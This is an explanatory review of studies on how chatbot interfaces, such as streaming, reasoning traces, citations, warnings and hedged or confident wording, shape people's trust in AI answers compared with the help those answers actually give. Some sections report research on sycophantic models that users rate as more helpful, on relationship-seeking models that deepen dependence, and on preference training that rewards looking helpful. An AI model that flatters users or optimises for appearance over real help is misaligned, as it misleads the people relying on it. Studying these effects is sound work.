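Even when researchers hide who wrote an answer, people still read it through an interface. To measure the interface's effect, researchers have to keep the words fixed and change only the presentation, for instance by making the text appear faster. If ratings then change, the wording can't be the reason.

A full test also needs to measure how well people do, because an interface that makes them read carefully can help them get more from the same text. Few studies both keep the text the same and measure performance. Most add something to the answer, such as an explanation or a link, which may be useful in itself.

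### The same answer, streamed or shown at once

Chatbots normally stream their answers, showing the words as the model produces them. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found a natural experiment on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. In March 2026 the site began storing answers to save money. When a visitor repeated an earlier question, the site chose at random between reusing a stored answer and having the model write a new one. The site's developers wanted stored answers to appear gradually too, but a software fault shortened the pauses. A typical stored answer took 0.3 seconds to appear, compared with 4.3 seconds for a new one.

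Visitors judged 265 texts both streamed and shown all at once. Leaving out ties, the same text won 57% of its votes when it was streamed and 29% when it appeared at once. When a text appeared at once, visitors were also 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect, relative to the answer beside it. The draw did not assign these particular texts, but a comparison that relies on it gives a similar penalty of 26 points.

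Part of the penalty for appearing all at once comes from the contrast with the other answer, which was usually still being written. When both answers in a pair were streamed, 5.6% of answers received a thumbs-up. The rate was 1.4 percentage points lower when both appeared all at once, and 3.0 points lower for an answer that appeared all at once beside a streamed one. Most people use one assistant at a time, so the 1.4-point drop is probably the better guide to everyday use.

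Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing the interface while keeping the text the same, and the effect on votes is large. But we can't tell from it whether streaming an answer makes people overrate it or showing it all at once makes them underrate it. Many of the questions were also very simple, such as asking for the capital of France, and nobody measured how much the answers helped.

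Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. People may give credit for work they can see, or they may find text easier to follow when it appears gradually. Slower streaming brought no detectable further gain in votes. However, visitors were less likely to ask a second question after a long wait, a drawback that the votes did not measure. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment that varied the wait before an answer began. People rated answers as more thoughtful after 9 or 20 seconds than after 2, but no clearer or more relevant.

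### Showing the model's reasoning

Some assistants also display a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its answer. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people worked on ten law school test problems with an AI that got five of them right by itself. One group saw only the AI's answer, and another saw the answer with a short summary of the reasoning. A third saw the full reasoning and then had to press a button to reveal the answer.

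| | Average score | Average guess | Overestimate | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 6.18 | 7.92 | 1.74 | 3.61 |
| **Answer and summary** | 6.11 | 8.07 | 1.96 | 3.83 |
| **Full reasoning, then answer** | 5.46 | 7.91 | 2.44 | 3.80 |

The summary made people trust the AI more but didn't improve their scores. Their guesses about their own scores hardly changed, so the experiment doesn't show that summaries widen the helpfulness gap. People who saw the full reasoning guessed no higher than anyone else, but they overestimated their scores the most because they did worse without realising it.

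The summary comparison is fairly easy to interpret because both groups used OpenAI's GPT-5, although the summary added words. The result for full reasoning is harder to interpret because GPT-5 does not show its full reasoning, so the researchers used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, for that group. They chose problems on which the two models did equally well, but the models may still write differently or make different kinds of errors. The button was another difference. About a tenth of the group found the reasoning too long or confusing, and some people asked the AI to shorten it.

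Both kinds of trace also made the tool more appealing, and people who found it more appealing tended to overestimate their scores more. The questionnaire measured appeal partly by how novel the tool felt, so some of that appeal may wear off.

### Explanations and sources

An interface can add a link to a source without changing the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, with help from an invented assistant called Theta. The researchers prepared the answers in advance and made half of them wrong. Each answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. The last column of the table shows the percentage of answers that people accepted, minus the 50% that were right.

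| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Excess acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer alone** | 67.2% | 78.2% | 22.7 points |
| **With explanation** | 78.2% | 82.8% | 30.5 points |
| **With sources** | 73.4% | 68.2% | 20.8 points |
| **With both** | 79.9% | 76.9% | 28.4 points |

People accepted more wrong answers than right ones when the answer came without an explanation or sources, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made them accept more of both. Sources improved their judgement by making them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

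Whether explanations cause overrating depends on how often the assistant is right. If Theta had been right 90% of the time, and people had accepted its right answers and its wrong answers at the rates they actually did, they would have accepted 68% of its answers without explanations and 79% with them. They would have underrated Theta either way, but less with explanations.

The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but never opened one and 20% for those without links. People chose whether to click, so some of the difference may come from more careful people clicking more.

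Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. This difference is suggestive at best, because only three questions had contradictory explanations, but it does show that some readers notice errors visible on the page.

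Even irrelevant citations can raise trust in an answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT their own questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. The researchers added citations after ChatGPT had written each answer, so the citations could not affect the wording. Some participants got relevant search results, while others got random links from other people's questions. Ding and colleagues report that random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did, and that five citations raised it no more than one.

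A random link does not support an answer, so any trust it adds is unwarranted. Participants checked the citations on only about 10% of the answers that had them, even though hovering over a citation to see its address counted as checking. However, answers with citations took slightly longer to arrive, and a delay can change ratings by itself.

### When do people check answers in ordinary use?

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) looked for signs of checking in 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies. In about three quarters of the pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in 28.7% of these cases.

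The answers often sounded as if they had sources. The assistant appealed to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of these cases, but only 1.3% of the answers included a web address. The word-matching method produced false alarms, so the first figure may be closer to 21%, which is still about sixteen times the share with an address.

Checking was concentrated in certain conversations. Among the longer ones, 14% of those that began with a request for technical help were in the most sceptical tenth, compared with 5% of those that began with a writing task. Technical users may object more often because they get an error message when they run faulty code, though the study did not test this.

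These records can't show how often people check answers in general. A user who looked something up elsewhere and then carried on counts as accepting the answer, and one who gave up and left doesn't count at all. The users had either published their conversations or agreed to share them, so they may not be typical, and saving the conversations may have removed some links. A language model classified the replies, and one person reviewed a sample of those it had marked as checking or disputing an answer.

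The records also don't show what causes people to check answers. Users were more likely to question answers that contained links, but those users may have already been doubtful and asked for the links.

### Lower trust is not better judgement

Many chatbots carry a short warning that AI can make mistakes. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared this with more detailed warnings by showing 500 people the same five prepared conversations about health. For 116 people, the only warning was the usual line at the bottom of the screen. The other 384 first read a series of cards that described particular risks and gave examples.

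The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, and cards about health lowered it more than general ones. People's confidence in deciding when to use AI for health information changed little, from 3.97 to 3.85, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues asked only about attitudes, soon after people had read about the risks. They did not test whether anyone became better at telling good advice from bad, and the confidence ratings can't show this because people can be confident and wrong.

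To see why lower trust isn't enough, suppose that an assistant gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No warning** | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 84 − 80 = 4 |
| **Warning that lowers all trust** | 56 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 64 − 80 = −16 |
| **Warning that improves judgement** | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80 − 80 = 0 |

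The first warning prevents four mistakes, but it also makes people reject 16 more right answers, so they go from slightly overrating the assistant to badly underrating it. The second prevents the same four mistakes without making people reject more right answers. Either warning could lower trust scores on a questionnaire. In Altay and Gilardi's study of headlines, AI labels worked more like the first warning.

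People's behaviour doesn't always match their trust, either. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish trust, a state of mind, from reliance, an action, and note that people may rely on a system for other reasons, such as saving time. A person in a hurry may distrust a chatbot and still do what it suggests.

### Thinking first, and being asked first

Another approach is cognitive forcing, in which the interface makes people think before they accept an answer, for example by having them commit to their own answer first. The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), which predates ChatGPT. According to *Is That Clear?* by Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), which summarises this research, making people deliberate can reduce overreliance, but people rate such designs less favourably.

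An interface can therefore move perceived and actual help in opposite directions. If the benefit of accepting fewer errors outweighs the extra time and any good answers people reject, the tool helps them more even though they think it helps them less. A company that chose designs by user ratings would drop the more useful design. This is much like appearance optimization, except that the ratings change the product's design rather than the model.

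Zhou and colleagues note that the effects of cognitive forcing vary between tasks and users. The button in the reasoning experiment was meant to make people think before they saw the AI's answer, but the group that had it scored lowest and trusted the AI no less than the group with summaries. This is weak evidence against cognitive forcing, because the group with the button also had a different model and a long trace to read.

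Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people everyday decisions to make, such as choosing a smart lock, and had an AI assistant ask half of them two questions about their preferences before it answered. Those people felt better understood and were more satisfied than the others. They also read the answer for an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 seconds for the others.

Two thirds of the prepared answers broke a requirement stated in the task, for instance proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week. People who had answered the questions accepted 52% of these faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% for everyone else. They also accepted more of the sound ones, at 76% compared with 61%. Overall, they accepted 60% of the answers, compared with 46% for everyone else, although only a third were sound.

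The text wasn't quite fixed in this test, because the assistant used people's replies to tailor its answers to their preferences. Some of the extra satisfaction was justified for that reason. But getting the right type of lock doesn't make its arriving a week late any more acceptable.

### When the interface shapes the text

Interface and training are harder to separate when a model has learned to write for a particular interface. Kim and colleagues suggest that preference training leads assistants to explain their answers by default, because people tend to prefer longer responses. If raters read answers in a chat window, training will favour whatever looks good there. That may include headings and bullet points, which can appear as stray hash signs and asterisks on a plain page. People might then rate the same text lower because it looks broken, even if the chat window hadn't made them credulous.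 The chat format can also affect the model directly, as in the tests where the chat template slightly worsened calibration.

The French votes suggest another way the interface's effect could become part of training's effect. Developers and researchers use such votes to compare models and can also use them to train reward models. Chen and colleagues found that the votes partly reflect how the site delivered each answer, but a reward model given only the text has no information about delivery. If delivery varied at random, it would mostly add noise. But if one model's answers usually appeared at once, the reward model could learn to penalise that model's style, and an assistant trained on it would avoid the style in every interface. Chen and colleagues did not train a model to test this.

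Showing people the same text in different interfaces measures how much the interface affects their ratings, but training may already have fitted that text to one of the interfaces. Researchers could separate the effects of training and interface by training one copy of a model on ratings from a chat window and another on ratings from a plain page, then showing both copies' answers in both formats. If people overrated each copy's answers mainly in the format it was trained for, changing either the training or the interface would reduce the overrating.

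## Does the gap fade as the novelty wears off?

A tool can impress people in one session and lose its appeal within a week. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that short evaluations may inflate new AI tools' scores for this reason. If novelty causes the helpfulness gap, perceived help should fall towards actual help as people keep using the same model for the same task.

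A fall in ratings alone doesn't show that the gap is fading, because the actual help may change too. In these invented cases, people estimate how many minutes a day a tool saves them, and researchers measure the actual saving.

| | Perceived saving, day 1 → day 10 | Actual saving | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novelty fades** | 30 → 12 | 10 → 10 | 20 → 2 |
| **Users bring harder work** | 30 → 20 | 10 → 0 | 20 → 20 |
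| **Users learn to use the tool** | 30 → 30 | 10 → 28 | 20 → 2 |

Someone who saw only the ratings would conclude that the novelty was wearing off in the first two cases. But in the second case, people still overrate the tool by as much as before. In the third, the gap closes even though ratings don't fall.

In real studies, outcomes can also change without a similar change in ratings. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), people using a chatbot as an exercise coach reported step counts that rose by about 68 for each day since enrolling, but their ratings of its usefulness hardly changed. The trend alone doesn't show that the chatbot caused the extra walking.

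The gap between perceived and actual help may shrink because users discover the tool's mistakes rather than because the novelty wears off. Researchers could test this by telling some newcomers about the tool's typical errors before they start. If those newcomers have a small gap from the first session, ignorance of the errors explains the gap better than novelty does.

### Two studies with twelve people

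*It Became My Buddy, But I'm Not Afraid to Disagree* (Kuang, Jahangirzadeh Soure and colleagues, 2026) followed eight usability professionals and four graduate students with internship experience. The participants watched recordings of people trying unfamiliar products and listed the problems those people ran into. In each of five sessions over three weeks, they analysed one video alone, one with a weaker AI assistant and one with a stronger one. Both assistants used GPT-4 but had different instructions. In the researchers' own check, 93% of the stronger assistant's suggestions were real problems, compared with 80% for the weaker one. The stronger assistant's suggestions covered 76% of the problems in the videos, and the weaker one's covered 54%.

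Participants rated their trust in each assistant and its efficiency from 1 to 5. Both ratings started high, dipped in the second session and recovered from the third onward. The dip was statistically significant but small, and the median trust rating was 4 in every session. One participant described being "very impressed in the first session" and more critical after noticing mistakes in the second. Others started sceptical and gradually came to trust the assistants.

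Kuang and colleagues call the dip a novelty effect, but novelty alone wouldn't explain the recovery, and the participant's account suggests that finding errors contributed to the dip. The actual help people got doesn't seem to have fallen at the same time. People listed an average of 5.5 problems per video when working alone, 6.6 with the weaker assistant and 8.2 with the stronger one, and the number did not drop significantly in the second session. But this measure favours the assistants, because accepting a suggestion added a problem to the list, and a fifth of the weaker assistant's suggestions were false alarms.

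Comparing the two assistants gives better evidence of early overrating. After the first session, people thought the two had almost the same expertise. From the second session onwards, they rated the weaker one lower, so a study with one session would have missed a real difference in quality. People also ignored only 8% of suggestions in the first session, compared with 13% to 18% in the next three.

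The later recovery in trust could mean that people had learned what each assistant was good for, or that they had become complacent. By the last session, they hardly paused during about two thirds of the videos they went through with an assistant. One participant had stopped double-checking the stronger assistant's suggestions, even though that assistant missed about a quarter of the problems.

Long, Gero and Chilton (2024), in *Not Just Novelty*, had 12 computer science researchers use a seven-step GPT-4 tool to write opening tweets that would interest the public in a technical topic. Each person had ten sessions over three weeks. Their average rating of the tool's usefulness rose from 5.47 out of 7 before they felt familiar with it to 6.32 afterwards. *Not Just Novelty* reports this as a 12.1% improvement, which is the 0.85-point rise divided by seven. Relative to the earlier rating, the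 rise was 15.5%.

Long and colleagues conclude that there was no novelty effect. Ratings clearly didn't collapse, but it is less certain that they rose. The average after the first session was 5.82, only half a point below the later figure. One participant, whose theoretical topics suited the tool badly, never felt familiar with it, so all ten of that person's sessions count as "before familiarity". If those ratings averaged 4, leaving them out would raise the "before" average to about 5.8 and cut the improvement to about half a point. Participants also decided in hindsight when they had become familiar with the tool. Some may have picked the point when it began to feel useful, which would make later ratings higher by definition.

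The tool may really have become more useful as people learned to adapt it. Their rating of the feature for editing the tool's instructions rose from 5.07 to 5.87, while their ratings of the seven steps stayed about the same. They judged 68% of their tweets accurate and unbiased before familiarisation and 86% afterwards. But they were judging their own work, and nobody wrote tweets without the tool for comparison, so the helpfulness gap could have grown or shrunk.

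A study of 12 people can show that a pattern occurs, and interviews can suggest why, but such a small sample is poor at showing how common or how large the pattern is. With 12 people, a before-and-after comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an average change only if that change is about 0.9 times the standard deviation of individual changes. If one user in ten reacts in a particular way, a sample of 12 has a 28% chance of including no such person. More sessions make each person's trend clearer but don't make the group more representative. All but one of the 24 people in the two studies had used AI tools before, so only these particular tools were new to them.

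### Four weeks with a friendlier or colder model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. The researchers trained a steering vector, a pattern that can be added to a model's internal activity or subtracted from it, for the language model Llama-3.1-70B. Adding the pattern made the model warmer and more interested in a relationship with the user, while subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. They created five versions, from strongly relationship-avoiding to strongly relationship-seeking.

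The trial randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version of the model. They talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, half of them about personal and emotional matters and half about UK policy. After each conversation, they rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the model was from 0 to 100. Once a week, they also rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over.

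Kirk and colleagues treated the likeability and engagement ratings as measures of "liking" and the sadness as a measure of "wanting". Research on addiction separates the two because people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people finding the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging over time, which fading novelty can't explain.

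People rated the friendly and cold versions almost equally helpful, with an average difference of 0.2 points that didn't change significantly over the month. But helpfulness ratings fell in the emotional conversations compared with the political ones, by 0.28 points per session, or about 5 points over the month.

Participants came to want the model more, even where they liked it less. Their sadness when each week's conversations ended rose by an average of 1.9 points per week, and by more with the friendlier versions. The rise came from the final week, when people were about to lose access, so some of it may have been a reaction to the study ending. About 23% of participants came to like the model less while wanting it more, though this counts even small trends. After a month, the friendlier versions had brought no detectable improvement in emotional or social health. Continued use is therefore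 weak evidence that a tool is still helping.

These results also suggest that novelty can affect training. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preferences from single interactions, when friendliness is most appealing. A reward model trained on first-session ratings would score friendliness higher than users would a month later. The model trained with it would stay friendly after the novelty wore off, so part of the novelty effect would become a training effect.

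Other studies of repeated use give little sign that people's ratings of usefulness generally fall. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a model on five consecutive days. Ratings of its usefulness rose by 0.14 points per session, whether or not the model adapted its answers to the user. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared sycophantic, neutral and challenging models in a three-week trial with 1,364 people. People consistently rated conversations with the sycophantic model as more helpful. Its users also became less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral model (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). The appeal of agreement thus lasted for weeks, as we would expect if training rather than novelty explained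 it.

In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), students' trust in the coding assistant Copilot tended to rise after they first used it in a lecture and fall after longer use. If novelty caused this, trust should have changed less among students who had used Copilot before, but their pattern was not significantly different.

None of these studies compared perceived and actual help on the same scale at every session, so they can't show whether the gap closed. But they make it unlikely that high ratings of AI's usefulness come mainly from novelty that fades within a few weeks.

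### Learning, dropout, updates and dependence

Companies that test websites have long had to work out why an effect changes over time. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), by researchers at Microsoft, describes a test that replaced the Outlook.com button on the msn.com homepage with one for a mail app. Users with the new button clicked it 28% more than users with the old version clicked theirs, but the difference shrank rapidly day by day. The researchers think confused users kept clicking in the hope of reaching Outlook until they learned that the button had changed, although the decline looked like fading enthusiasm for a new feature.

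To isolate the effect of experience, Hohnhold and colleagues (2015) proposed staggered starts, like those in the factorial experiment described earlier, with people assigned at random to the early or late group:

effect of experience = average for experienced users − average for new users

To measure the helpfulness gap, researchers also need to measure actual help in both groups. Suppose experienced users think they save 20 minutes a day and really save 15, while newcomers think they save 25 and really save 10. Experience has reduced the gap from 15 minutes to 5, half through lower estimates and half through learning to use the tool better. Staggered starts also help if the model changes during the study, because the change affects both groups at once.

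Sadeghi and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need a late-starting group. It follows one group with the new feature and another without it, then subtracts the second group's change over time from the first's. This removes changes that affect both groups equally, but a seasonal change in the feature's effect can still look like an effect of experience.

Dropout can raise average ratings even if nobody changes their mind. If 100 people rate a tool at 5 on average, and ten who gave it a 2 then leave, the average among those who remain is 5.33. Staggered starts don't solve this, because disappointed users have already left the experienced group but are still among the newcomers. Researchers can limit the analysis to people who finish, as Akbulut and colleagues did. The rise they found therefore can't come from a changing sample, but it may not apply to the 108 people who dropped out. Paying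 people to keep answering after they stop using the tool would help. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 91% of those who had at least one conversation stayed to the end, and dropout didn't differ between versions.

Developers may also change a model during a study, sometimes without telling anyone, and researchers can change it too. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot in which the team had to retrain the counselling model. A change in ratings between the first and last weeks could then be due to the new model rather than to users' growing experience. The safest solution is to freeze the model. Kirk and colleagues ran fixed versions of an open model, while Kuang and colleagues prepared their suggestions in advance and used a date-stamped version of GPT-4 for live replies. But in a study lasting many months, a frozen model may start to disappoint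 people who have newer ones at home, so researchers should record what other AI tools participants use.

Growing dependence could keep the gap open or widen it. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), people writing with an AI trusted it 0.11 points more on a 7-point scale with each exchange, while their belief in their own ability fell by 0.12. People who lose confidence in working alone may think the AI helps them more, even if its help hasn't changed.

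Users' unaided ability may also decline. Suppose a job takes someone 60 minutes alone and 50 with AI, a saving of 10 minutes. If it later takes them 70 minutes alone and still 50 with AI, the measured saving has doubled, although they work no faster with AI than before. Researchers can detect this by testing everyone without AI at the start and end, and by including a group that never gets the tool. But the people who depend on AI most may refuse to work without it, as METR found with its developers.

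## What happens when confident wording is removed or added?

A tuned model's answer may be longer, better organised and more accurate than a base model's, as well as more confident, so comparing the two can't show how confident wording alone affects readers. Researchers can test that by adding or removing phrases such as "I'm certain" or "it might be" while trying to keep the rest of the answer the same. They call the removal an ablation.

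### Four ways to change the tone

The most direct way to test the effect of confident wording is to edit saved answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of an answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". Researchers then know exactly which words differ between the two versions. But the edit makes the answer a little longer, and a doubtful opening may clash with the confident paragraphs below it.

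Hedges can also carry information about whether an answer is right. If a model writes "I'm not sure" mainly when it is wrong, deleting the phrase removes that information, and adding it at random misleads people. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) measured how informative hedges are by converting the wording of answers into confidence scores, using a small model trained on people's ratings of such phrases. On a test of hard factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini sounded surer in a right answer than in a wrong one 76% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Telling the model to hedge when unsure raised this to 81%. For a large Qwen3 model, whose ordinary wording carried almost no information, the same instruction raised the figure from 51% to 70%.

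Telling a model to sound more or less confident produces more natural text than editing its answers does, but it can also change the substance. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked a model how to make sloe gin. It normally gave a recipe, but when told to be cautious and uncertain, it said it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained ordinary gin instead. Zhang and colleagues found that putting remarks such as approval or criticism before a question could raise a model's stated confidence without bringing it closer to the model's internal probabilities.

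Researchers can also steer a model by adding a pattern to its internal activity, as Kirk and colleagues did to make a model warmer or colder. This lets them vary a trait's strength gradually, but the added pattern may have side effects, as Fein and colleagues found with reward models. Anyone who steers confidence this way therefore has to check whether accuracy has changed.

The last method leaves the answers as they are and estimates statistically how much people's votes depend on style. It works on real conversations but can adjust only for features that someone has measured. It is also hard to separate the effect of an answer's length from the effect of the extra content that longer answers often contain.

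### Accepting less or judging better

If people accept fewer wrong answers after reading a hedge, or a warning outside the answer, they may have become better at spotting errors, or they may just be accepting fewer answers overall. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signal from noise, separates the two effects.

The theory assumes that each answer seems plausible to some degree and that a reader accepts it if its plausibility exceeds a threshold. Right answers seem more plausible on average, but the two groups overlap. In the simplest version, plausibility follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The distance between the two averages, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well the reader tells right from wrong:

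d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. It is about 1 for 84%, 0.5 for 69%, 0 for 50% and −0.5 for 31%.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Hedging could reduce the number of wrong answers that people accept from 50 to 31 in two ways:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Correct verdicts | Helpfulness gap |
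|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Confident answers** | 84 | 50 | 1.0 | 67% | 17 points |
| **Hedges raise the threshold** | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 69% | 0 points |
| **Hedges improve judgement** | 84 | 31 | 1.5 | 76.5% | 7.5 points |

The helpfulness gap here is the share of answers that people accept minus the share that are right. It disappears when people raise their threshold for accepting an answer, because they then accept 100 of the 200 answers, and 100 of the 200 are right. But 31 of the answers they accept are wrong. People whose judgement improves still overrate the assistant slightly, but they make fewer mistakes. So a style change that closes the gap doesn't always help people most.

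### Hedges at random and hedges on mistakes

Kim and colleagues ran their experiment before the one with the assistant Theta, and many of the same researchers designed both. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some people worked without AI, and others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions. Everyone could look things up. For two of the groups with AI, the researchers added hedges to a random half of the answers. One group saw hedges in the first person, and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but".

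When the AI's answers had no hedges, people agreed with 80.9% of them and got 63.9% of the questions right. First-person hedges reduced agreement to 74.8% and raised accuracy to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges also reduced agreement and raised accuracy, but by amounts that could be due to chance. People without AI got 74.2% right, so first-person hedges undid most of the harm from an unusually unreliable assistant but didn't make people more accurate than they were without it.

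Most of the improvement appeared whether or not a particular answer was hedged. In the first-person group, accuracy was 75.7% on hedged answers and 73.6% on unhedged ones, both about ten points above the group that never saw a hedge. Seeing the AI express doubt on some questions may have made people more careful on all of them. The groups may also have differed to begin with, since the researchers excluded 38% of the responses.

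Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested hedges that did carry information. They asked 210 people to read exchanges from recorded puzzle games, in which a person described a piece and an AI, GPT-4.1, tried to place the right one. The readers decided whether to accept each placement, and only one group could see the board. Among those who could not see it, people who read the AI's original messages accepted 78% of its wrong placements and could not tell right placements from wrong ones.

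A second group without the board read messages with a precise description of the piece added by the researchers. A third group read the same descriptions, but with hedges on about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. Hedges reduced acceptance of wrong placements from 59% to 36%. Acceptance of right ones fell only from 79% to 74%, which could be due to chance. Message length can't explain the difference between these two groups, because it differed by only about one word on average.

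The d′ values below are approximate because they are calculated from the average acceptance rates in both studies. For the medical questions, the comparison is between unhedged and hedged answers within the same group.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random first-person hedges (Kim and colleagues)** | 92.2% → 89.2% | 56.4% → 48.0% | 1.26 → 1.29 |
| **Random impersonal hedges (Kim and colleagues)** | 94.8% → 83.1% | 67.2% → 52.0% | 1.18 → 0.91 |
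| **Hedges only on mistakes (Poelitz and colleagues)** | 79% → 74% | 59% → 36% | 0.58 → 1.00 |

Random hedges made people stricter without clearly improving their judgement. A random hedge is no more likely to appear on a wrong answer than on a right one, so it can improve judgement only by prompting people to check. People in the first-person group did report searching the internet more often for hedged answers than for unhedged ones (34% compared with 23%). Hedges on mistakes raised d′ from 0.58 to 1.00, but the researchers placed them using the correct answers, which a real assistant doesn't have.

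Poelitz and colleagues therefore tested a more realistic version, in which the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went. In this study, that uncertainty was no better than chance at identifying the AI's mistakes. People rated how confident the AI sounded at 57 out of 100, close to the 59 it received when the hedges were on mistakes and well below the 86 it received with no hedges. But misplaced hedges didn't bring the same improvement in judgement, and the researchers warn that they can do more harm than good.

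First-person hedges in the medical experiment made people more accurate but also less willing to use the AI. Their average willingness was 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for unhedged answers. Training on these ratings would have discouraged the wording that helped users most.

### Can people use a model's own confidence?

On factual questions, a model's internal probabilities can be a better guide to its errors. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much of this information reaches readers. They asked 301 people how likely each of 40 answers was to be right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right.

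When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they rated a right answer higher than a wrong one about 59% to 60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Steyvers called this a "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know" (UC Irvine, 2025).

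In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanations. People were more confident in answers that were worded more confidently. They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated the right answer higher 54% of the time with long explanations, and 57% of the time when they saw only the answer and a phrase saying how sure the model was. Making a tuned answer longer could therefore lead people to overrate it more, even if the wording were no more confident.

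Telling a model to sound unsure also changed its reasoning. Asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When told to express doubt, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. Some of the fall in people's confidence may therefore have come from bad arguments rather than the words "not sure".

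Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if wording matched the model's confidence, reusing only the ratings from the second experiment in which an answer's wording happened to match. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. These people had often seen mismatched wording, so the estimate can't show how they would respond to an assistant whose hedges they had learned to trust.

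Judging the AI more accurately did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions better. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to people who can't look up a better one. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

In a test reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), an answer's opening phrase strongly affected whether people relied on it. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's". They relied on 68% of answers that began "I'm fairly sure it's", and on the same share of those that began "I would answer it's", which states no level of certainty. People may therefore still take an answer as fairly confident after explicit claims of certainty are removed. All these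 percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases may not mean much.

### Do people notice fewer errors in confident answers?

Hosking and colleagues told five models to answer either cautiously or assertively, or gave them no instruction about tone. Crowdworkers then marked the errors they found, while the researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. Leaving out answers in which the model refused to help, the shares with factual errors were:

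| Instruction to the model | Errors found by crowdworkers | Errors found by researchers | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Be cautious** | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| **None** | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| **Be assertive** | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

As assertiveness increased, crowdworkers reported fewer errors and the researchers found more. Crowdworkers therefore seem to have missed a much larger share of the errors in assertive answers. The last column is only a rough detection rate, because crowdworkers may have marked some correct statements as errors and the researchers checked only some of the answers.

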